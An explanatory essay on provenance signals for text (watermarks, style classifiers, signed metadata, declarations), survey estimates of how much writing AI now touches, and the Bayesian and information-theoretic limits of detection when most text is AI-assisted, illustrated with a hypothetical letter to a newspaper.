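# What Provenance Signals Mean When Most Text Is AI-Assisted

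## Kinds of provenance signal for text

Provenance signals for text are marks, records and estimates that indicate how a piece of writing came into being, and in particular whether an AI system helped to produce it. Some sit inside the words, some travel beside the words in a file, and some are only guesses from style. They would be easy to interpret if every text came either from a person or from a machine. A great deal of writing now falls somewhere between, and a single paragraph is enough to show how. Suppose a resident of a small town writes this to her local newspaper:

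> The footbridge at Mill Lane closed in Febuary and nobody at the council can say when it will open again. I used to walk my daughter to school over it. Now we go round by the main road, wich adds twenty minutes and has no pavement for the last stretch. Two other familys have started driving instead. I would like a date, even a bad one.

That is 66 words, three of them misspelled. A chatbot could come into it in five ways:

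1. Spelling correction: she asks for the spelling and nothing else. Three words change and the other 63 stay hers.
2. Polishing: she asks for a version that reads better. Back comes "The Mill Lane footbridge closed in February, and the council has yet to offer a reopening date," and more in that vein. The facts, their order and the grievance are hers. Perhaps half the words are not.
3. Translation: she wants her Polish neighbours to read it. The model picks every word of the Polish and adds nothing to the content.
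4. Summary: an editor short of space asks for one sentence and gets "A resident wants a reopening date for the Mill Lane footbridge, whose closure adds twenty minutes to the school run." The wording is the model's, and so is the decision to drop the missing pavement.
5. Full drafting: she never writes the paragraph. She types "complain to the paper that the Mill Lane footbridge is shut" and the model supplies everything else, possibly including a daughter she does not have.

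All five results are AI-touched text, meaning text that an AI system generated, rewrote, translated, summarised or corrected at any stage. Spelling correction and polishing are assisted editing, meaning AI changes to a text a person wrote. They produce a text of mixed authorship, with some words from her and some from the model. The translation does not have mixed authorship in this sense because none of its words are hers, though most people would still call it her letter.

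### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit.

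The random draw is there because several tokens would often do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both good, and a random number decides between them. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", however, the only right continuation is "Mathematica". In the footbridge letter, the bridge could be "closed" or "shut", but almost nothing except "minutes" fits after "adds twenty".

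Researchers measure this freedom of word choice as entropy, which varies with the subject, the software's settings and the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the options further. Better models may therefore leave less room to hide a signal in their word choices.

### Four families of signal

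A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that can be detected with a secret key. The company that runs the model adds it as the text is generated. To choose between "overcast" and "grey", for example, the software uses a number computed from the key and the few preceding words (the last four tokens, in the experiments by Dathathri and colleagues on SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme) instead of an arbitrary random number. Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from dice. The game plays just the same, but someone who knows pi can check the list of moves against its digits afterwards.

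A choice between two words can carry a signal and still look random. Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, gave an example in an interview with China Science Daily by 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue "today's weather is" with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the chance is still 50%, but each key shifts it, and a detector with the key used can add up the shifts over a few hundred words.

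Checking for the mark requires the key or access granted by its owner. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, among others, and to some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations for access case by case. A key detects only its own provider's mark, so Anthropic's detector can't find the mark in text from Gemini, Google's model.

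A watermark survives copy and paste because it consists of the words themselves. It fades as people replace those words, and a short text may contain too little of it to detect. The footbridge letter, at 66 words, would be hard to check for a watermark even if AI had drafted all of it. Older watermarking methods swap synonyms in a finished text or insert special characters into it, which Dathathri and colleagues say can leave noticeable artefacts. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now use add no characters.

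A classifier is software that estimates AI involvement from style, without any key. The approach long predates chatbots. Erz (2026), in *On AI Text Watermarking*, describes a 1963 study that used the statistical habits of the suspected authors to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. Modern classifiers such as Pangram look for the habits of models. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly". Anyone can build a classifier and run it on any text without help from the company behind the model. Copying and pasting makes no difference because the classifier doesn't rely on anything attached to the text.

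Because no one plants a pattern for it to detect, a classifier relies on whatever difference happens to exist between human and machine prose, and that difference may shrink as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues add that classifiers do poorly on kinds of text unlike those in their training data and may wrongly flag some groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. OpenAI built its own text classifier and shelved it in 2023, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

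Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of origin that software attaches to a file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under its *Content Credentials*, the program or device that produces a file collects statements about it, called assertions, combines them into a claim, and signs the claim on behalf of whoever vouches for it. The signed bundle is called a manifest. Any program that supports the standard can check a manifest, because checking requires no secret. Claude, for example, attaches these credentials to image files, and Anthropic offers a free tool that looks for them.

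Ordinary metadata does not survive copy and paste. If the resident signs a document and a friend pastes its text into an email, the email will not include the provenance record. Re-saving a file in another format or taking a screenshot can also lose the record. For plain text, the C2PA specification encodes each byte of the record as one of 256 invisible characters and places these among the visible ones, so that copying the passage also copies the record. The Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text* describes this method. A programming library, PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, covers it and two others in the specification, a comment block for structured files and a tag for web pages.

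A provenance record stored in invisible characters is easy to remove, because stripping them out leaves the visible text unchanged. Bergmann (2026) also points out in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* that these characters can break data systems and create security risks. For images, OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks, treating metadata as the more informative signal and watermarks as the more durable one (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). The same trade-off holds for text, except that a text watermark is far easier to damage than an image watermark.

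Declarations and process records come from the writer's side. A declaration is a statement from the writer or publisher, such as "I used a chatbot to correct the spelling". Anyone can read it, but nobody can confirm it from the text alone. A process record is a log that the writer's software makes while the text is being written, such as a word processor's version history or a list of keystrokes and pastes. Anyone to whom the writer shows the log can check it. When a passage is pasted elsewhere, its declaration or log is lost unless somebody pastes that too. However, an honest declaration or a complete log could give enough detail to tell the footbridge letter's five versions apart.

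The company behind a model can also store everything the model writes and search those records for matches, as Dathathri and colleagues describe. This approach needs scale and coordination, and it raises privacy concerns because the company has to keep every user's conversations.

### What a test result is worth

Watermark detectors and classifiers both make mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 passages carry OpenAI's watermark, and that each passage is 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words. The base rate is the share of all the texts that have the property being tested for, here 10%. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the test wrongly flags. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector finds the mark in about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of this length when the company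 sets it to a false positive rate of 1%.

The detector flags 80 of the 100 marked passages and 9 of the 900 unmarked ones, so 80 of its 89 flags, or about 90%, are correct.

Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 passages carry the mark. The detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags are right. Its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if the property is present than if it is absent, is still 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag, so odds of 1 to 9 become 80 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99.

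The ratio of 80 applies under favourable conditions. It is higher for longer passages. At 400 tokens, the detector catches about 95% of marked passages, which gives a ratio near 95. The ratio is substantially lower for mathematical text, because the model has little choice of words.

A missing flag is easier to misread. In the first example, the detector does not flag 911 texts, 20 of which carry OpenAI's watermark. Even a perfect detector could not show that a person wrote the other 891, because they could include text from Gemini or from a model that adds no watermark. Erz, who admits to simplifying here, therefore goes too far in writing that we can be "reasonably sure" a person wrote a text that shows no pattern. OpenAI's public image checker sensibly gives no verdict on an image's origin when it finds no signal.

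### Why the question became practical in 2026

For several years text watermarks were mostly a research subject. Anthropic traces the approach it uses to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google began marking Gemini's text in 2024. That year OpenAI decided against using a ChatGPT watermark that had been ready for almost a year. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if the watermark were introduced, and also cites technical problems. A company that was the only one marking its text had reason to expect some customers to switch to a competitor.

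European law has required companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output since 2 August 2026, with a later deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

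OpenAI chose to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the European Union, though business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on. Anthropic marks the output of its supported models worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Bergmann reports that some Claude users said they were cancelling. Tools for removing watermarks spread quickly online, although hardly anyone had objected when Google watermarked Gemini's text two years earlier.

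## How much text AI now touches

In August 2026, about 24% of pages on the crawlable web contained text that AI had generated or edited. Among open-access biomedical papers, the figure had already reached 89% by December 2025. Some of that gap is probably real, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted. The web team judged each page as a whole, while the biomedical team looked for any sign of AI wording in papers that typically run 5,000 words. One paragraph polished by AI could therefore be enough for a paper to count.

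### Estimating a share from word counts

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-touched without deciding whether any particular text is. Liang and colleagues did this for conference reviews in 2024 with a mixture method. They measured how often certain words, mainly adjectives, appear in reviews that people wrote before chatbots and in reviews that a model wrote on request. They then found the blend of the two that best fitted the word counts in newer reviews. Suppose an adjective appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences under study. AI sentences then make up 20% of those under study, because 80% of 2 plus 20% of 12 is 4. The real calculation does this for many words at once. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites the resulting estimate that 16.9% of review sentences at EMNLP 2023, a language-technology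 conference, were AI sentences.

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the sample of AI text. Two teams that prompted models in different ways put AI use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 35% and 18%. The method also produces false positives. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody used chatbots to write papers, and it attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. They corrected their later figures for these false positives.

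Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use without sample AI text. They looked for words that became abnormally common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, such as "delves" and "potential", and attributed the excess to AI. They concluded that AI had been used on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, the main biomedical index. People still quote that figure, but two of the same researchers have since shown that it was far too low.

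Their newer study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), covers 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles. For each of 379 marker words, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many papers would have used the word without AI. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The older method would take the difference, 17 percentage points, as the minimum share of abstracts touched by AI. But AI can't add "these" to an abstract that would have contained it anyway, so the newer method looks only at the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word. About a quarter of those gained it, so the newer method estimates that AI touched at least 25% of all abstracts.

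Let q be the observed share of papers with the word, p the share expected without AI, r the share of AI-touched papers that contain it, and β the share of papers that AI touched. Then q = (1 − β)p + βr. Nobody can observe r, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p)/(1 − p).

With a single word, this minimum is far below the real share, because many AI-touched abstracts never use "these". The researchers therefore counted papers that contain at least one word from a large set. With a large enough set, nearly every AI-touched paper contains one, so the minimum comes close to the real share. On simulated collections where the AI-touched share was known, the method was accurate to within 2 percentage points. It puts the AI-touched share of full papers at 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. For abstracts in 2024, it gives 31%, more than double the older estimate.

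The weak point is p, the share of papers that would contain at least one of the marker words without AI editing. With one set of 251 words, 83% of papers already contained at least one in 2022, and 95% did in 2025, so the estimate of roughly 70% for that set rests on the 17% of papers that used to have none. If scientists have picked up these words from reading AI prose, and the 83% would have risen to 88% without any AI editing, the same data would give 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that some people now avoid the notorious words. They think both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing, which seems plausible for 2025 but will get harder to defend each year.

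### Classifiers and surveys

The third method runs a classifier on each document and counts the flags. It can compare newspapers, websites or countries in detail, but the classifier's mistakes carry over into the count unless researchers correct for them. If the classifier flags a share f of all texts, wrongly flags a share a of human texts and catches a share s of AI texts, the true share of AI texts is (f − a)/(s − a). Researchers estimate a from texts written before ChatGPT and s from labelled test collections, which go out of date as new models appear.

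Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection, built the classifiers behind most of the recent large counts of AI text in web pages, news articles, conference reviews and social media posts. Agreement among those counts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) left Pangram's commercial model out of their estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* because they found that it tends to miss the same texts as Pangram's open model.

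Surveys can pick up light AI help that leaves no trace in the text. In a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and only 8% to write a first draft. But people may under-report, and surveys can support very different estimates depending on whether they ask about regular use or any use. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimated that about 10% of papers published in 2024 showed signs of AI, and found support in a survey in which 9% of researchers reported using it for writing frequently or very frequently. Holzwarth and colleagues, whose estimate for the same year is five times as high, cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% had used AI for writing assistance.

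### Web pages

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ran Pangram's open model on every page and Binoculars, a different type of detector, on the English pages, then corrected for both detectors' errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

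The share varies widely around the overall 24%. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, and 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Among the few hundred domains at the centre of the web's link network, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, it was 11.6%. Among the least connected domains, which include small businesses and personal sites, it was 27.5%. The non-English figure is the least reliable, since the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in non-English tests.

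*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, used the same archive and Pangram model but reported a much lower number, with significant signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but that explains only part of the gap. If the model wrongly flags about 1% of human pages, as it seems to at Pew's settings, and catches 72% of AI text, as in one of the tests by Visokay and colleagues, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with little text and used a more sensitive setting, which flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and probably picks up more edited text. Until someone reconciles the two studies, any figure from 13% to 33% is defensible for English-language pages.

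New pages show signs of AI much more often than the web as a whole, which includes decades of older material. Of the pages in Pew's July sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and they aren't a random subset. But Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also found 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite found more AI in a narrower sample of 55,400 English-language articles and listicles published between January 2020 and March 2026, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The primarily AI-generated share reached 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed at around half since early 2025.

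AI's share of new articles can level off at half while its share of the whole web keeps rising, because the new AI articles accumulate. But Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share is rising faster over time, which accumulation alone would not cause. Probably either AI is also spreading to other kinds of page, or site owners are using it to rewrite old ones.

### News

The most detailed study of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of the articles as AI-touched, with 5.2% fully generated and 3.9% mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish,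 possibly because local bilingual papers use AI for translation. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news stories to be flagged (4.5% against 0.7%), and some of their authors were senators and Nobel laureates.

The share has probably risen since. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,000 news articles from November 2026. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, leaving 188, or about 19%. The sample was meant for testing detectors, so this figure is only a hint of how much AI text the press publishes.

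### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Outside biomedicine the figures are lower, partly because the methods are stricter. Elazar and Antoniak applied both the mixture method and Pangram to arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints. For 2025 computer science papers other than literature reviews, the mixture method gave 18.9% and Pangram gave 23.3%, which is reassuringly close for two such different tools. For literature reviews, they gave 28.2% and 43.3%, respectively. In civil and environmental engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates from shifts in word frequency that AI use in abstracts rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025.

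AI use spread to mathematical writing later. *SnapJudge* (2026) trained detectors on mathematical writing and tested one random proof from each paper in a monthly sample of arXiv papers. At a threshold that flagged only about 1 in 12,000 proofs from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 17.6% of proofs by August 2026.

Conference reviews are among the most heavily AI-written texts measured so far. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a graded classifier on the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. It labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which makes the classifier, but also tested it on reviews from 2022 as a control, and it wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. AI text was less common in the submitted papers, of which about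 61% were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half AI-generated.

Some AI peer reviews are intentional. For its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

### Companies, governments and everyday writing

In the broadest study of institutional writing, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang and colleagues applied the mixture method to four large collections of text running to September 2024. By late 2024 AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in 537,413 corporate press releases, about 18% in 687,241 consumer financial complaints, nearly 14% in 15,919 United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in job postings by small firms. Growth seemed to have levelled off by then, but the researchers could not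 tell whether AI use had stopped spreading or newer models had become harder to detect. A lasting plateau looks unlikely, since the web figures went on to rise faster. The nearest recent figure for governments is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 5.8% of .gov pages for August 2026, which covers the public pages of American government bodies but not their letters or internal documents.

Pangram collected about a million social media posts from five platforms over two months by asking users of its Chrome extension to share results for the posts they scrolled past, 404 Media reports. According to The Decoder, the fully AI-generated share of posts longer than 250 words from April to June 2026 was 41% on LinkedIn, 31% on Medium, 29% on X, 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack. The share was generally lower for shorter posts, and 98% of Reddit replies were human-written. People who install an AI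 detector may not read the same things as everyone else, but the sample does reflect what someone actually saw.

Private writing is mostly unmeasured. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues, but those figures don't measure how many emails, essays or work documents they write or edit with one.

### What counts as AI text

The share can change more than tenfold depending on what researchers count. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, published an unusually open example. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran about 970 submissions through Pangram, which splits each paper into pieces and reports the percentage that look AI-generated. The table shows the share of papers at or above each percentage.

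| Length of each piece | At least 50% of pieces flagged | At least 90% flagged | All pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.16% |

By the detector's count, AI wrote much of 70% of these papers and all of 2.16% of them, but neither figure is a good summary. A long piece can count as AI text even when a person wrote some of it. The detector has less to go on with short pieces. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, it didn't flag every 100-word piece in any of them, so the 2.16% is certainly too low.

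The marketing software company Ahrefs analysed 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI text in 74.2% of them, as Gandon (2026) notes in a message to a web standards mailing list. Only 2.5% were purely AI. The share of new pages counted as AI therefore depends heavily on whether the count includes pages that mix AI and human text.

Counts of AI text mostly miss light editing, partly by design. According to Desai and colleagues, Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, whereas some academic test collections count as AI any human text that has gone through a model, even when a typical edit changed only 2% of the words. The footbridge letter, whose three spelling corrections changed about 5% of its words, could be human under one definition and AI under the other. The NeurIPS chairs also tested 12 kinds of AI use on ten passages from 2022.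 Pangram flagged none of the passages that a model had proofread, copy-edited or translated, and none in which AI had written the last 20% or less. The test was small, but its results fit the way the classifier works.

SnapJudge tried to count polished texts separately, using a version of its detectors trained to distinguish human, AI-polished and AI-generated writing. Run on recent arXiv papers, this version classified at most 1.1% of passages as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as generated. The researchers had expected far more polishing and concluded that people now use AI for more than that. They may be right. In tests the detectors recognised 31% to 56% of polished proofs, and even at the lower rate, 1.1% would correspond to a true share under 4%. But the test passages had been fully rewritten for fluency and clarity. Fixing a few commas would leave much less to detect, and nobody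 knows how many papers have been edited that lightly.

Studies that sort texts into only two groups can miss some AI assistance. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that its percentages probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, because many reviewers form their own judgement and then have a model polish the wording. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers only detectable AI use, so it counts applicants with undetected help as non-users.

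### Use and disclosure

Few writers disclose their use of AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged, and 7 disclosed it. Of the newspapers that published them, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated conditions and 2 banned it.

Disclosure rules do not reliably reveal AI use. ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organisers still ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews, and alerted the people overseeing each paper only when both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated. They called detectors "far from perfect" and did not want to punish reviewers who had formed a sound judgement and used AI for the wording. The NeurIPS track also asked authors to state how they had used AI. Its chairs rejected 22 papers because at least half of the text looked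 AI-generated and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance, according to a December 2025 *Nature* report by Naddaf, cited in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026).

### Is it nearly all text?

AI use has been measured well in biomedical papers, nine in ten of which showed signs of it by the end of 2025. The share has probably grown since. Signs of AI were less common in individual passages than in whole papers. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found them in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. The share of papers also varied by country. Their estimates for the whole of 2025 were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 28% for the United Kingdom, though some of the country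 figures may be too low.

A fair estimate is that AI was used in about half of new English-language web articles, and in about half of machine learning conference reviews if light editing counts. Among long LinkedIn posts, 41% are AI-generated, even without counting AI-assisted ones. By every direct measurement, human-written text is still the large majority on the web as a whole, in American newspapers, on government sites and on most of Reddit.

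The claim that most text is AI-assisted could still be true of much professional writing if it counts text in which AI only corrected a comma. In a survey of 816 researchers that ended in April 2024, half had used AI to fix grammar or rephrase text. Chatbots have become far more common since then. A corrected comma looks the same whether a person or a model made the change, so these uses can't be identified from the correction alone.

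## What a mark can tell a reader when nearly all text is AI-assisted

How much a reader learns from evidence depends on what they already believed. Someone who knows that nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of AI learns little from finding such signs in one more. They can use simple arithmetic to work out how little, and to see which questions a mark can still help answer.

Suppose the editor who received the footbridge letter runs every letter to the newspaper through a watermark detector. For simplicity, suppose it also recognises every provider's mark, which no real detector does. The letters are about 150 words long. The detector finds a mark in 80% of the letters that AI touched and wrongly finds one in 1% of the others. These are OpenAI's rates under favourable conditions, so assuming them for every AI-touched letter is generous.

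### Bayes' rule for a mark

Call the share of letters that AI touched π, the detection rate s and the false positive rate a. Out of all letters, a share πs are AI-touched and flagged, and a share (1 − π)a are untouched and flagged. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that AI touched a flagged letter:

odds after a mark = π/(1 − π) × s/a

The same reasoning for letters without a flag gives:

odds after no mark = π/(1 − π) × (1 − s)/(1 − a)

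In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is again 80 for a mark and about 0.2 for a missing mark. At a base rate of 95%, a mark raises the odds that a text is AI-assisted from 19 to 1 to 1,520 to 1.

| Share of letters AI touched | Probability after a mark | Probability after no mark | Uncertainty before the test (bits) | Average information from the test (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
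| 10% | 90% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 98.8% | 17% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 79% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 95% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With the same error rates, the detector changes the editor's belief by 80 percentage points in the top row and by less than five at 95%.

When nearly all text is AI-assisted, the detector's quality is also harder to notice. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that no company with a deployed text watermark has published how it calibrated its detector, so nobody outside can check the false positive rate. If the editor's detector wrongly flagged 5% of untouched letters instead of 1%, a flag would be right only 64% of the time at a base rate of 10%. At a base rate of 95%, it would still be right 99.7% of the time, mostly because of the base rate, since even a detector that flagged letters at random would be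 right 95% of the time.

This is bad for people who write without AI. If 95% of a million letters are AI-assisted, 50,000 are not. The detector wrongly flags 500 of those, out of 760,500 flags in total. The editor can reasonably be 99.9% sure that each flag is correct, so those 500 writers have almost no chance of being believed.

### The ceiling on information

The last two columns of the table give uncertainty and information in bits. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, derives both from surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit, an event with 95% probability has 0.07 bits, and one with 5% probability has 4.32 bits. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is the average surprise. At a base rate of 95%, it is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits.

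Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy that a test brings:

information = H(before) − [P(mark) × H(after a mark) + P(no mark) × H(after no mark)]

At the 95% base rate, the editor's uncertainty about a letter, measured as entropy, is 0.29 bits before the test. The test detects a mark in 76% of letters, and the remaining uncertainty about each of those is 0.008 bits. For the other 24% it is 0.735 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.18 bits, so the test supplies about 0.10 bits (the difference before rounding).

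The information a test supplies can't exceed H(before), because entropy can't be negative. As the base rate approaches 100%, H(before) falls to zero, and so does the information from any test. The French AI company Mistral announced a watermark and detector in December 2026, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 95%, such a detector would supply 0.16 to 0.19 bits, and a perfect one would supply 0.29.

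A test supplies the most information when the base rate is neither very high nor very low. *Applications of information theory in plant disease management* (2008), which deals with predicting crop disease, gives a formula for the best base rate. It is 50% for a perfect test and about 45% for the editor's detector, which supplies 0.58 bits at that rate. If the same error rates applied at the prevalence measured so far, the detector would supply about 0.49 bits on a web page, where 24% of pages are AI-touched, and 0.21 bits on a biomedical paper, where 89% are.

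A detector also loses information when it reduces its score to yes or no, as OpenAI's does. Benish gives the example of a medical test on which sick people score somewhat higher than healthy people, with a lot of overlap. The full score gives 0.106 bits about who is sick, and the best yes-or-no cutoff gives 0.071, so a third of the information is lost. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release detectors that report a confidence score, mainly so that outsiders can test them. A score would also help the editor, though the same limit would apply.

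### Asking about the amount of AI

The ceiling applies only to the question of whether the writer used AI on the letter at all. If nearly everyone uses AI for something, the answer is almost certainly yes before any test is run. Whether a model wrote most of the letter may still be very uncertain.

Suppose 5% of letters are untouched, 65% are lightly edited and 30% are mostly generated. The detector finds a mark in 1% of the untouched letters, 5% of the lightly edited ones and 80% of the mostly generated ones. Out of 10,000 letters, it would flag 5 untouched, 325 lightly edited and 2,400 mostly generated, or 2,730 in all.

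AI was involved in 2,725 of the 2,730 flagged letters, so a flag raises the probability of AI involvement only from 95% to 99.8%. But 2,400 of the flagged letters are mostly generated, so a flag raises the probability that a letter is mostly generated from 30% to 88%. Of the 7,270 letters without a flag, 600 are mostly generated, so the absence of a flag lowers that probability to 8%. The detector provides about 0.02 bits of information about whether AI was involved and 0.44 bits about whether it wrote most of the letter.

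These shares are assumptions, and so is the 5% detection rate for light editing. Anthropic says that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark is only in the handful of corrections, which may be too few to detect. The detection rate for pure proofreading could therefore be close to the false positive rate. The 5% allows for some editing that goes beyond proofreading. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

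| Change to the assumptions | Mostly generated, before the test | After a mark | After no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 88% | 8% |
| Detector flags 1% of lightly edited letters | 30% | 97% | 8% |
| Detector flags 20% of them | 30% | 65% | 10% |
| Detector flags 80% of them | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| 10% generated, 85% lightly edited | 10% | 65% | 2% |
| 60% generated, 35% lightly edited | 60% | 96% | 24% |
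| No untouched letters, 70% lightly edited | 30% | 87% | 8% |
| Detector flags 17% of generated letters | 30% | 61% | 27% |

Even if no untouched letters remained, a mark would still be almost as useful for judging whether AI drafted a letter. Its usefulness depends far more on how often the test flags letters that AI only edited. If editing left as strong a mark as drafting does, a flag would raise the probability that AI drafted the letter only from 30% to 32%, which is too little to help the editor.

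The editor therefore has to decide what counts as editing. If she cares who chose the words, a letter translated by Claude belongs with the generated letters, and a mark on it is correct. If she cares who had the grievance about the footbridge, the translation is still the resident's letter, even though it carries a full-strength mark. Marks are then common among letters whose content came from a person, and her situation is closer to the rows with 20% or 80%.

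### Counting marks across a population

How much AI text a whole collection contains is another open question. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) argue in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks are better for answering it than for judging single texts. They compare this to epidemiologists tracking a disease by testing wastewater instead of, or as well as, individuals. They add that a mark someone can remove from one text is much harder to remove from most texts at once.

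The formula that corrects classifier counts for errors, (f − a)/(s − a), also works for marks, where f is the share of texts flagged, a is the false positive rate, and s is the share of AI-touched texts the detector catches. If a is 0.01, s is 0.80, and the detector flags 761 of 1,000 letters, the estimated share of AI-touched letters is (0.761 − 0.01)/0.79, or 95%, give or take about three points, even though each flag gives the editor almost no information about the letter it is on.

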